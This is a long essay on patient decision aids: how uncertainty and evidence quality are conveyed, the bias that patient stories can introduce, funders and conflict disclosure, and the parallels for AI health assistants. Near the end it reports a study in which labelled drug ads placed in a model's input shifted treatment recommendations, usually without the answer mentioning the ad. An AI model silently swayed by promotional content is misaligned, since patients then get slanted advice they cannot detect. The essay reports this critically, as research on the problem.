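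A low rating means that the evidence is weak, and the treatment may still turn out to work very well. The standard wording also uses a code that few patients know. Someone who reads "may reduce strokes" has no reason to think the writer chose "may" over "probably" to signal weaker evidence.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Experts often leave uncertainty out because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. The topics were unemployment, migration, tiger numbers and global temperature, none of them medical. Some participants saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty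 and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with showing the number alone.

| Added to the number | How uncertain it seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust very little, while the vague sentence reduced it a good deal more. This may be because "somewhat higher or lower" gives no size, so readers pictured a wider range than the real one, which was about 5% either way. Some loss of trust in a number is also reasonable when the number is uncertain.

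Adding only the word "estimated" to a number didn't make it seem less certain. In a further experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers rated an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

Readers seem to notice a range without paying much attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers found the number about equally uncertain. An aid that gives "2 to 5 in 100" should therefore explain what the range means for the choice, for example that the drug might not prevent any strokes.

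People also react to ranges differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on mammography, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women mostly wanted to see it.

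### Aversion to ambiguity

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two further studies in which a vague admission of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than a range did. It suggests that the cause may be ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. In the classic example, many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, although they have no reason to expect fewer red balls in the second urn.

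Ambiguity aversion matters for balance because options often differ in how much they have been studied. If an aid compares an old drug with a new one that doctors have barely studied, some patients will choose the old drug because its figures are more certain. That preference is legitimate, but a developer could also create it artificially by giving a range for one option and a single number for the other, or by expressing doubt about the benefits but not the harms. The case for matched formats therefore applies to uncertainty too.

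### Labels for weak evidence

Not mentioning the quality of evidence also influences readers. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials with 2,140 American adults. Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the second trial, the graphic described the evidence as high quality, described it as low quality, or didn't mention its quality.

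| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear eye protection | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

People who saw no label responded much like those who saw "high". Compared with no label, the "low" label reduced trust by 0.25 standard deviations and perceived effectiveness by 0.19. It had no significant effect on intentions in this trial, although in the first trial people who saw "low" were slightly less willing to wear eye protection than those who saw "high". People may assume the evidence is good unless told otherwise. Schneider and colleagues also consider the possibility that people start from a neutral position and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

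Longer explanations may have less effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) tested wording used by IQWiG, the German institute behind the prostate cancer aid. More than 1,500 people each read one of eight summaries about a fictitious tinnitus drug. Saying that studies "indicate" the drug may help, rather than "show" that it can, made no significant difference. Some summaries also gave up to three reasons for doubt: the trials were small, the participants had worked in noisy places, and the company had not published all its studies. Of the readers given all three reasons, 47% still thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those given two. The results for three reasons and for one didn't differ significantly.

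Plain language seems to work better than GRADE's own terms, though not well. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, described a trial of wearing glasses against COVID-19 to adults in the United States and Norway. These were the shares who correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was, among people who saw no margin of error:

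| Description of the uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Almost none of the participants who saw no margin of error understood how precise the result was. Among those who saw one, only 21% to 36% did, depending on the version and country.

### What published aids do

For the 2021 update of the standards, IPDAS researchers examined 471 publicly available aids. Of these, 97% gave a year of creation or update, but a third cited no scientific references. Among the 314 with references, 44% cited at least one systematic review, 39% a guideline and 23% a randomised trial. Only 14% of aids reported how good the evidence was, and 14% described any part of how the developers had found and selected it.

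Readers of the other aids can't tell strong evidence from weak, and sometimes can't tell whether any evidence exists. *Patient decision aids* (Gheondea-Eladi, 2019) compared 20 randomly chosen aids with the full set of options and outcomes that each decision logically involved. Twelve aids left out some of these. An aid on prediabetes, for example, covered lifestyle changes alone and with the drug metformin, but not metformin alone, and it didn't explain whether anyone had studied that option. Eight aids lumped several options into one.

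The same analysis reports 12 aids with ambiguous wording in its results section but 6 in its abstract. One aid stated that scientific studies "don't show that saw palmetto helps with urinary problems". A man reading this can't tell whether researchers tested the supplement and found no benefit or never tested it properly. The first would be a reason not to take it, while the second would leave open whether it works.

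Only 2 of the 20 aids clearly acknowledged gaps in knowledge. Gheondea-Eladi concedes that finding out how many of the others had gaps to acknowledge would require a review of the medical literature. The sample is also small, and some of the objections are strict. For example, one aid lost marks for saying that nobody can know in advance whether they will be affected, without adding "or not".

### Should uncertainty be a minimum requirement?

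IPDAS 5.0 moved the criterion on uncertainty around probabilities from the essential to the enhancing tier. The best argument for the change is that an aid can meet the minimum without giving any probabilities, so it would be odd to require it to describe the uncertainty around them. Most people also misunderstand margins of error, and none of these experiments shows that stating uncertainty helps patients choose in line with their values.

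But essential criteria are supposed to prevent harmful bias, and Schneider and colleagues found that people overrate a treatment when nobody tells them that the evidence is poor. The researchers argue that disclosing the quality of the evidence is vital in individual medical decisions, even if public health campaigners might be tempted to leave it out.

This second argument supports making it essential to describe the quality of the research, rather than restoring the demoted criterion, which concerns the numbers. Stacey and colleagues say an aid can meet the demoted criterion with either a range or a phrase such as "our best guess is". The experiments suggest that these are not equivalent, since readers can miss a mild hedge, and a stronger one reduces trust more than a range does. The criterion on research quality is also only enhancing, but it has a stronger case for being essential because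 it applies to aids without numbers and a developer can meet it in one sentence, such as "The studies were small and the company has not published all of them, so the benefit may be much smaller than this."

### Doubt about an assistant's own answer

With an AI assistant, both the research and the answer itself are open to doubt. The model may give the wrong figure, attach a figure to the wrong drug or misinterpret the question, and the mistake will look just like a correct answer. The two kinds of doubt are independent, since an assistant can correctly report that the evidence is very weak or get a well-established number wrong.

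Ordinary hedges obscure this distinction. If an assistant writes that a drug "may reduce strokes", the phrase could mean that the drug helps only some people, that reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty, or that the assistant may have the facts wrong. Looking up the answer elsewhere would help only in the last case.

Developers mostly handle the problem with a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this notice with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. Four groups read cards describing particular risks, each with an example conversation. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce them. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations.

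The cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by 0.26 more than general ones. Explaining the mechanism had no clear effect. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a model than people who saw only the notice (3.85 compared with 3.97). Many wrote that they would check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

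Zhou and colleagues see this as a correction of excessive trust, partly because the people who knew least about language models had trusted them most. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure whether participants became better at telling good answers from bad ones. A general warning helps them little with that, because it applies equally to every answer.

A more useful signal would vary with the answer. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which models' confident tone did not always match their accuracy. They also cite studies in which seeing an AI system's confidence helped people adjust their trust and reduced over-reliance.

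But calibration alone isn't enough. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to doubt. A single confidence figure for a long reply also doesn't show which of the numbers in it is likely to be wrong. And a model's confidence may not reflect the strength of the evidence, since it could be rightly 95% sure that the best available estimate is 3 in 100 even if that estimate comes from poor trials.

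An assistant could use separate sentences for weak evidence and for claims it couldn't source, and attach each to something the user can act on. For example, it might write that reviewers rate the evidence on strokes as low certainty because the trials were small. It might then write that it found no source for the bleeding figure and that the user should check it with a pharmacist.

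## Do patient stories bias the choice?

Many developers of decision aids add patient stories, which are written, filmed or acted accounts by people who have faced the same decision. A figure such as "15 in 100 men need incontinence pads" shows how common a problem is but not what it is like to live with, which a man who wears pads can describe. But readers may then base their choice on his case and disregard how common the problem is.

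### What stories add and how they mislead

Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues (2013), in *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?*, say that stories provide emotional and social information that routine leaflets usually lack. People are also poor at predicting how they would feel about an illness or a procedure, and some research has found that stories reduce these errors. Stories may also be easier to remember. In an experiment on opioid prescribing guidelines, people who read a story recalled more than people who read a summary, with fewer false details.

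But each story covers only one patient, and *The narrative bias revisited* explains that letting a few accounts outweigh statistics is formally an error, because it ignores how many people each source covers. In the classic 1977 example, a few brief personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average ratings did.

Narrators also have their own values. Bekker and colleagues point out that a narrator may mention only the facts that mattered to him and describe some options in more emotional terms than others. A man who had surgery because he couldn't bear to leave the cancer in his body may barely mention incontinence. Someone who copies his choice has adopted his priorities, even if his result was typical. Developers can correct a false impression of the odds by choosing more typical patients, but that doesn't keep readers from adopting a narrator's priorities.

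### The heart treatment experiments

In two studies published in 2001, researchers asked people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine that they had angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. They chose between angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, and bypass surgery. All read that 50% of patients benefit from angioplasty and 75% from bypass. Most also read accounts by invented patients, and the researchers varied how many of the bypass patients had benefited.

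| Study and version | Angioplasty stories | Bypass stories | Chose bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, in proportion to the statistics | 1 good, 1 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 44% |
| Study 1, out of proportion | 1 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad | 30% |
| Study 2, in proportion to the statistics | 2 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 37% |
| Study 2, out of proportion | 2 good, 2 bad | 2 good, 2 bad | 34% |
| Study 2, no stories | None | None | 58% |

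The mix of stories made a clear difference in the first study but not in the second, where the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that the proportionate version in the first study had twice as many stories about bypass as about angioplasty, whereas every version with stories in the second had four of each. The extra stories about bypass may have mattered more than the ratio of good results to bad ones.

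More strikingly, far fewer people chose bypass when they read any stories at all, even in the right proportions. Bypass is major surgery, and the stories may have made people think about what they would have to go through, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. We can't tell from the experiment whether people gained that insight or overreacted to one bad outcome, because no particular share of people choosing bypass would have been correct.

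Ubel, who had worked on those studies, then looked for a way to reduce the stories' influence. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, used the same choice and varied how they presented the cure rates. When the rates appeared only in prose, 41% of people chose bypass after reading a representative mix of stories and 20% after reading an unrepresentative one. When a pictograph (an icon array) and a quiz reinforced the rates, the shares were 38% and 44%, not a significant difference.

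A second study tested the pictograph and the quiz separately. The quiz had no effect (27% chose bypass with it and 28% without it), while the pictograph raised the share choosing bypass from 27% to 40%. That rise alone doesn't prove that pictographs counteract stories, since a pictograph could simply make the higher cure rate of bypass more impressive. The first study is better evidence that they do, because the mix of stories stopped affecting the choice in that study.

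A summary in another form may not work as well. Bekker and colleagues describe an experiment on two kinds of dialysis in which people tended to follow the narrator's choice even when they were given a table summarising the facts.

### How general is the effect?

*Does narrative information bias individual's decision making?* (Winterbottom, Bekker and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 17 studies. In five of them, stories influenced decisions more than statistics or no extra information did. The effect appeared in three of the seven studies with first-person stories and two of the ten with third-person stories. According to a critical summary by the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination in York, the studies had 3,986 participants, mostly students or members of the public making imaginary decisions, and only one study used validated measures.

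This review found that studies of first-person stories were about twice as likely to show an effect, though with so few studies the difference may be chance. Bekker and colleagues later overstated the finding when they cited the review for the claim that first-person stories tend to be "twice as persuasive", because how often studies show an effect is not a measure of how large the effect is.

All 13 studies in their 2013 review found that people's judgements or decisions differed when an aid included a story. The 2008 review counted only effects on decisions, while the 2013 review also counted effects on judgements, such as how frightening cancer seemed, so the two results may not conflict. Stories therefore seem to change how people think about a choice more reliably than they change the choice itself.

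### Outcomes, experiences and decisions

"Patient story" covers very different material, which may explain some of the conflicting results. Shaffer and Zikmund-Fisher (2013), in *All Stories Are Not Alike*, propose classifying stories by purpose, emotional tone and content. The content can be of three kinds, illustrated here with the choice about prostate cancer:

- An outcome story tells how things turned out: "I had surgery and the cancer has not come back."
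- An experience story describes what the illness or treatment is like: "For the first months I planned every outing around toilets."
- A process story explains how someone decided: "I asked both specialists what they would watch for, then thought about what I could live with."

In theory, outcome stories carry most of the risk, because readers treat these stories as evidence of what will happen to them. Shaffer, Hulsey and Zikmund-Fisher (2013) tested the other two kinds, process and experience stories, in *The effects of process-focused versus experience-focused narratives*. They asked 300 women to imagine having early breast cancer and to choose between mastectomy and removal of the lump with radiotherapy. Before learning about the treatments, the women watched process stories, experience stories or none. The stories came from fictitious survivors and were either all positive or mixed in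 tone. Women who saw process stories spent more time searching for information. Those who saw experience stories found it easier to imagine the treatments and rated their own decisions more highly.

The researchers reported no evidence of the bias that outcome stories cause. This is encouraging, but it isn't strong support for treating the types of story differently. None of the women saw outcome stories, so the experiment did not compare the types directly. Its five groups had about 60 women each, too few to rule out a moderate effect on choices. Feeling better about a decision also doesn't show that the decision was better.

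The categories also overlap. A man who describes living with incontinence after surgery is telling an experience story, but he is also reporting how his operation turned out. Process stories are easier to separate from results, though readers can still learn a bad way of deciding from them, such as doing whatever a friend did. Gheondea-Eladi proposes that reviewers check stories for such shortcuts.

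One group of developers has adopted the distinction anyway. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* describes an aid for people with an inherited risk of cancer. Early users liked personal stories and found them reassuring, so the developers included process stories as optional reading. They worried that readers might follow whichever narrator seemed most like them, and that pictures of the narrators could make this more likely.

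### Why the standards have no heading for stories

The founders of IPDAS considered 12 areas, including patient stories. Stacey and Volk report that stories were the only area left out of the 2006 checklist, because the evidence conflicted.

The evidence was still mixed when the collaboration returned to the question. *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021) found 170 new articles, but only 44 concerned decision aids or patients' decisions, even loosely defined. Some of the research showed that stories improved knowledge or changed behaviour, and some showed no effect. One review it cites, *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, found that aids with stories were associated with lower-quality decisions, but most of the articles that review covered didn't report what kind of stories the aids used.

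Members of the 2021 team differed on the value of stories but agreed that the evidence did not justify requiring them. They thought that persuasive outcome stories might be unsuitable when the options are evenly matched, and that process and experience stories could help.

Version 5.0 drew on the 2021 review, so unsurprisingly the published criteria have no heading for stories. Stacey and colleagues list no criterion on stories among those that voters added, removed or rejected, which suggests that nobody put one to a vote. Experience stories can still help an aid meet the seventh qualifying criterion, although a plain description of life with the consequences would also suffice.

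The 2021 conclusion is a good reason not to require stories, but it doesn't explain why there are no rules for aids that include them. IPDAS has conditional criteria for other features, such as reporting the source of personalised risk estimates if an aid uses them. Currently, an aid could show six delighted surgical patients and nobody who chose surveillance, and a rater could object only under the general criterion on balance.

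### Equal or proportional?

A rule would have to define a balanced set of stories, and the obvious definitions conflict. Suppose an operation leaves 90 of 100 patients well and 10 with lasting pain. If balance means equal numbers, an aid would include one good story for each bad one. Readers would learn what both results are like, but half the stories would be bad, five times the true share. If balance means proportional numbers, the aid would need nine good stories for each bad one. The ratio would be right, but readers would have to get through nine similar accounts and might give little thought to the bad one.

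Patient stories may be more persuasive when they agree. In an internet survey, 1,616 middle-aged and older Americans decided whether to recommend surgery for imaginary patients. Two testimonials that agreed had a strong effect on their answers, while a single one had no significant effect. Reading nine satisfied patients' stories in a row could therefore strongly sway people towards a treatment, even if the stories accurately represent its results.

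Proportional representation also doesn't work when an aid has only a few stories. If 90% of patients do well after the operation, an aid with room for four stories would need 3.6 good ones and 0.4 bad ones, which rounds to four and none and leaves out the harm. Picking four patients at random doesn't solve this, because all four would be well about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A proportional set would need 1,000 stories to include one about a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

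Patients can't tell stories about some outcomes because they don't know they experienced them. The invented drug from earlier sections prevents one stroke per 100 people, but nobody can tell which of the 97 people who avoid a stroke did so because of the drug, while patients who bleed can describe it vividly. Cancer screening has the opposite problem, because someone treated for a harmless tumour usually can't know that it was harmless and may believe the test saved their life. Shaffer and colleagues cite an argument that stories of this kind drove the backlash against American advice on PSA screening.

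Developers sometimes use a looser standard. *Comparative Effectiveness of a Web-Based Patient Decision Aid for Therapeutic Options* describes a sickle cell disease aid whose developers chose stories "to represent a range of positive and negative experiences". That standard prevents them from omitting either kind of experience entirely, but it sets no ratio between the two. Gheondea-Eladi would instead require that the stories as a set not tilt the choice towards one option. Testing for this means comparing readers with people who saw no stories, but as the 2001 experiment shows, the choices people make without stories aren't necessarily the right ones.

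Equal numbers of good and bad stories seem the better rule if an icon array also shows how common each result is. Readers can learn from the array that, for example, 10 in 100 patients have lasting pain, but they need a description to understand what the pain is like. Without the array, equal numbers are risky. In Fagerlin and colleagues' first study, where the cure rates appeared only in prose, an unrepresentative mix of stories halved the share of people choosing bypass. The aid should also give each option the same number of stories, at similar length.

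### Forum posts and invented patients

An AI assistant that searches the web can quote patients from forums, where nobody has selected the stories for balance. People who post are not a random sample of patients, and the search terms narrow the sample further. A man who asks whether anyone regrets prostate surgery will get posts by men who regret it, with no indication of how many don't.

Shaffer and colleagues describe several experiments. In one on home birth, one-sided social media comments shifted people's attitudes, particularly when the comments included personal stories, but comments from several perspectives did not. In another, reports submitted to the American database of suspected vaccine side effects made people less willing to accept the HPV vaccine, although the reports were not particularly plausible. People in a third study gave stories from an anti-vaccination website as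 much weight as stories from a neutral news site. An assistant therefore can't rely on naming the forum to help people judge how much weight to give a post. It should quote accounts from more than one side and give the best available figure for how often each result occurs, or say that it found no figure.

An assistant can also invent a patient to illustrate an outcome. *The effect of simulated narratives that leverage EMR data on shared decision-making* describes an earlier pilot of simulated stories based on electronic medical records. Invented patients avoid the bias that comes from which patients choose to post their stories, and an assistant can give each option an account of the same length and tone. But invented patients can still sway readers, as they did in the heart treatment experiments.

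Personalisation adds to the risk. Shaffer and colleagues report that people become more absorbed in a story when they identify with the character, can picture the plot and find the account realistic. An assistant that knows a user's age, job and family could easily write a story about a very similar patient who chooses surgery. It would be safer to leave out those details, label the patient as invented, and write a matching story for each of the other options.

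## Who pays for decision aids and AI assistants, and does disclosure help?

The people who choose the figures, layout and stories in a decision aid may gain from what the reader decides. A maker of surgical robots earns more if more men have surgery, while an insurer may save money if more of them choose surveillance. IPDAS 5.0 requires every aid to state who paid for its development. But there is little evidence that such statements protect readers, and in some experiments disclosure made advice worse.

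### Who makes decision aids

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Information About Decision Aid Developers*, last updated in May 2025, attributes about 256 public aids to 65 developers. Most are universities, hospitals, health ministries and professional bodies. NHS England has 15 aids, the University Hospital of North Norway 14 and the Catalan health ministry 12. Healthwise, an American producer, has 88, about a third of the total. No drug or device maker seems to be listed under its own name, but a company can pay someone else to write an aid.

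Healthwise's share of all aids is probably smaller than that. *An international environmental scan of the scope and characteristics* (2024) covers 785 free online aids, 30% of them Dutch, but the Ottawa list has no obviously Dutch developer.

Patients often don't pay for decision aids themselves. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* describes how the nonprofit Informed Medical Decisions Foundation produced aids with a for-profit company, Health Dialog, which supplied them through health care organisations and employers. Those buyers have their own interests, even if the aid itself is neutral. An insurer, for example, may buy an aid because informed patients have fewer operations.

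The Foundation later became part of Healthwise, another nonprofit. In February 2024 WebMD bought Healthwise's operating assets, including its content and client relationships, for its WebMD Ignite division. WebMD's parent company, Internet Brands, is a portfolio company of the investment firms KKR and Warburg Pincus. According to WebMD Ignite, the enlarged business would serve more than half of American hospitals and 17 of the 20 largest health insurers.

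WebMD Ignite also helps hospitals attract patients, with services that include "guaranteed leads" and campaigns to increase referrals to important departments. A hospital can buy an even-handed aid about surgery and an advertising campaign for its surgeons from the same supplier. This does not show that the new owner has slanted an aid. But the essential IPDAS criterion covers only the money for development, so an aid that the nonprofit paid for could meet it by accurately naming the nonprofit as the funder, without disclosing who owns the aid now.

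### What the standards ask for

For the IPDAS chapter *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids*, Barry, Chan and colleagues (2013) looked for evidence that such disclosure reduces biased decisions. They screened 874 titles and found two relevant papers, neither of which measured any effect on decisions. They still wanted stricter rules, because patients may not know that a funder sells one of the treatments in the aid, and because many aids never go through independent peer review.

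Barry and colleagues asked for disclosures in plain language, next to the clinical information and in a similar font. They also proposed a new criterion, that an aid should report having received no money from companies that sell the tests or treatments it covers.

Version 5.0 includes a similar criterion, but only in the enhancing tier, along with the criteria on the interests of authors and their institutions. An aid can therefore meet every essential criterion without disclosing its author's stake in the choice. The 2006 checklist included an item on reporting whether an aid's authors stood to gain or lose.

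People who write the standards also have interests. The 2013 chapter has six authors, three of whom declared payments from the Informed Medical Decisions Foundation, which received royalties from Health Dialog. The review by Abhyankar and colleagues defined balance, and one of its authors declared reimbursements from companies that develop decision aids and from Janssen Scientific Affairs, part of a drug company. Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput argue in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted* that the IPDAS scoring instrument reflects its developers' preferences, which almost always match their interests, broadly defined. The point about preferences is hard to deny, since any list of criteria expresses them. But if "interest" is defined that broadly, everyone has one, and having one is no reason to trust one developer less than another.

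### Producers' policies and patients' reactions

Elwyn, Dannenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Trustworthy Patient Decision Aids*, contacted 25 producers about their policies on competing interests. Eleven did not reply and two declined. Of the 12 that provided data, half had a policy. Some thought disclosure was enough, while others excluded contributors with certain interests. If producers without a policy were less likely to reply, the true share is below half.

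The 2021 IPDAS review *Addressing conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, which covers research from 2010 to 2019, found no published study of how the IPDAS rules on conflicts affect patients' decisions. Five studies had checked whether aids contained the required disclosures, but none had checked whether the disclosures were true. In other areas, researchers who compared disclosures with public payment records found that up to 23% of guideline authors had left out a financial tie, and that 33% of conference speakers who had received payments had omitted or understated them.

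Even complete disclosure may not make patients more cautious. In one survey in the review, only 8% to 11% of participants considered surgeons with a conflict of interest less trustworthy, while 72% to 74% regarded them as the top experts in their field. The reviewers therefore warn that disclosure could increase trust in an aid. They recommend stating the nature and value of the interest and how it relates to the subject. They also want IPDAS to consider measures beyond disclosure.

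People who have doubts about an aid's funding don't necessarily think it is slanted, either. In *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, 95% of the family doctors who assessed an aid on hormone replacement therapy agreed that it was balanced, but only 42% agreed that it was free of vested interests. So at least half found it balanced without being convinced that it was independent. They may have been right on both points, or they may have missed an omission that the funder wanted.

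### How disclosure can make advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment on disclosure in 2005. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, after getting a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. The researchers paid some advisers more when the participant's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. They told some participants that their adviser was paid more for a high estimate.

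| Adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the participants ended up with higher estimates than if nobody had told them. The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel free to pursue their own interest once they have given fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a 2011 paper, the same team reported further experiments that supported both explanations.

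In experiments published in 2013 by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice. One reason is what the 2021 IPDAS review calls insinuation anxiety, the worry that rejecting the advice would signal distrust. For example, a patient whose surgeon discloses a payment from a device maker may worry that rejecting the surgeon's advice would seem like an accusation of corruption.

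These results apply only partly to decision aids. A patient who reads a leaflet at home can ignore it without offending anyone, so the pressure should mostly disappear. Moral licensing could still affect the leaflet's writers, because a sponsor's staff may feel that a funding statement entitles them to present their product more favourably. Nobody seems to have tested this with decision aids.

### When disclosure helps

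Critics of the coin experiment pointed out that its advisers were strangers who had nothing to lose by exaggerating. Later research identified several conditions in which disclosure works better:

- The adviser can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that people who had to disclose a conflict, and could avoid it, often chose to avoid it.
- Bias has a cost. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could penalise the adviser.
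- The adviser's profession expects its members to put clients first. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure could then remind advisers of that norm and make their advice less biased.
- The reader sees unbiased advice at the same time. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that a direct contrast helped people discount biased advice sufficiently.
- The person can decide in private, or hears about the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Both reduced the pressure to comply in the 2013 experiments.

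Several of these conditions depend on people other than the patient. A hospital that buys aids or a body that certifies them can reject a sponsored one, but a patient who reads the funding statement the night before an appointment usually has no other aid to consult. Disclosure rules may therefore help more by discouraging developers from accepting sponsors' money than by alerting readers.

Even a full account of the developer's finances would miss financial interests in the research behind the aid. Barry and colleagues cite a review of 57 drug trials in which manufacturer-funded trials had more favourable results than independent ones, and differences in quality did not explain the gap. A university with no commercial income can base an aid on manufacturer-funded trials and accurately report no conflict of interest.

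### How AI assistants earn money

AI assistants earn money from subscriptions, from businesses that build products on the models, and increasingly from advertising. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). In January 2026, after the press reported internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss, OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT.

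According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below an answer, while the more expensive plans have none. OpenAI chooses the advertisement partly by the content and intent of the conversation. It says that advertising runs on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape answers or see conversations.

OpenAI has loosened its rules on health ads in ChatGPT. Its February launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), promised that no ads would appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that in April the company ended its default block on ads near medical advice. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative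 or a close friend. It lets selected American advertisers promote hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, health insurance and disease awareness campaigns, among other things, but not invasive or high-risk procedures.

Under these rules, a man who writes that he has just learned he has prostate cancer should see no ads. Someone who asks in general terms how surgery compares with radiotherapy might see one, possibly from a hospital that performs the surgery. The hospital may advertise itself but not the operation. Because OpenAI considers whether a conversation reveals a sensitive personal situation, people who reveal less about themselves seem more likely to see an ad.

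Hospitals are already buying advertisements in ChatGPT. Pennic (2026) reports in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* that WebMD Ignite, which owns Healthwise's decision aids, now plans and runs ChatGPT campaigns for American hospitals in collaboration with OpenAI. One of the first campaigns promotes cardiology at an academic medical centre.

Google is also testing ads for medicines. The trade journalist Barry Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*, quotes a company statement that its test of ads in AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google Search, now includes "certain pharmaceutical products". The test began in October 2026, covers only the United States and includes prescription drugs. The ads appear in sections labelled "Sponsored". OpenAI's list of health advertisers does not include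 prescription drugs. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

Users may also reach a model through a business other than its developer. This business, usually called an operator, builds an assistant on the model and writes standing instructions that users normally don't see. A hospital could tell its assistant to mention the hospital's robotic surgery programme whenever someone asks about prostate cancer. The patient would see an answer that brought up surgery first, with nothing marking it as advertising.

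### Do models and users notice the sponsor?

An advertisement in a model's input can affect its answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with and without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

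The ads mostly shifted the choice between acceptable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. Such influence is hard to spot, and it affects the very choices that decision aids exist for. Only 29.9% of the free-text answers the researchers examined mentioned the advertisement. The French medical blog post *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) gives results by company for the versions of February 2026. The effect exceeded 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect, so susceptibility isn't inevitable.

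The experiment differs from advertising in ChatGPT, where the model has no access to the ads by default. But when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, the ad is shared with the model, which is much closer to the experiment. Promotional text could also reach a model through a web search or an operator's instructions.

People seem to overlook sponsored content too. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 179 participants used a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The ads were for products rather than treatments, and they were part of the answers, whereas OpenAI and Google place ads separately. Still, the study suggests that user satisfaction is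 a poor test of whether an answer is free of commercial influence.

### What one line could disclose

A decision aid needs only one funding statement because everyone reads the same document, but in a conversation with an AI assistant, the relevant financial interest can change from one answer to the next.

| Interest | What one line could state | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement beside the answer | Who paid for it | Whether advertising income affects how the developer designs the assistant |
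| Operator of the assistant | "This assistant belongs to a hospital that offers surgery" | The instructions, and how they changed the answer |
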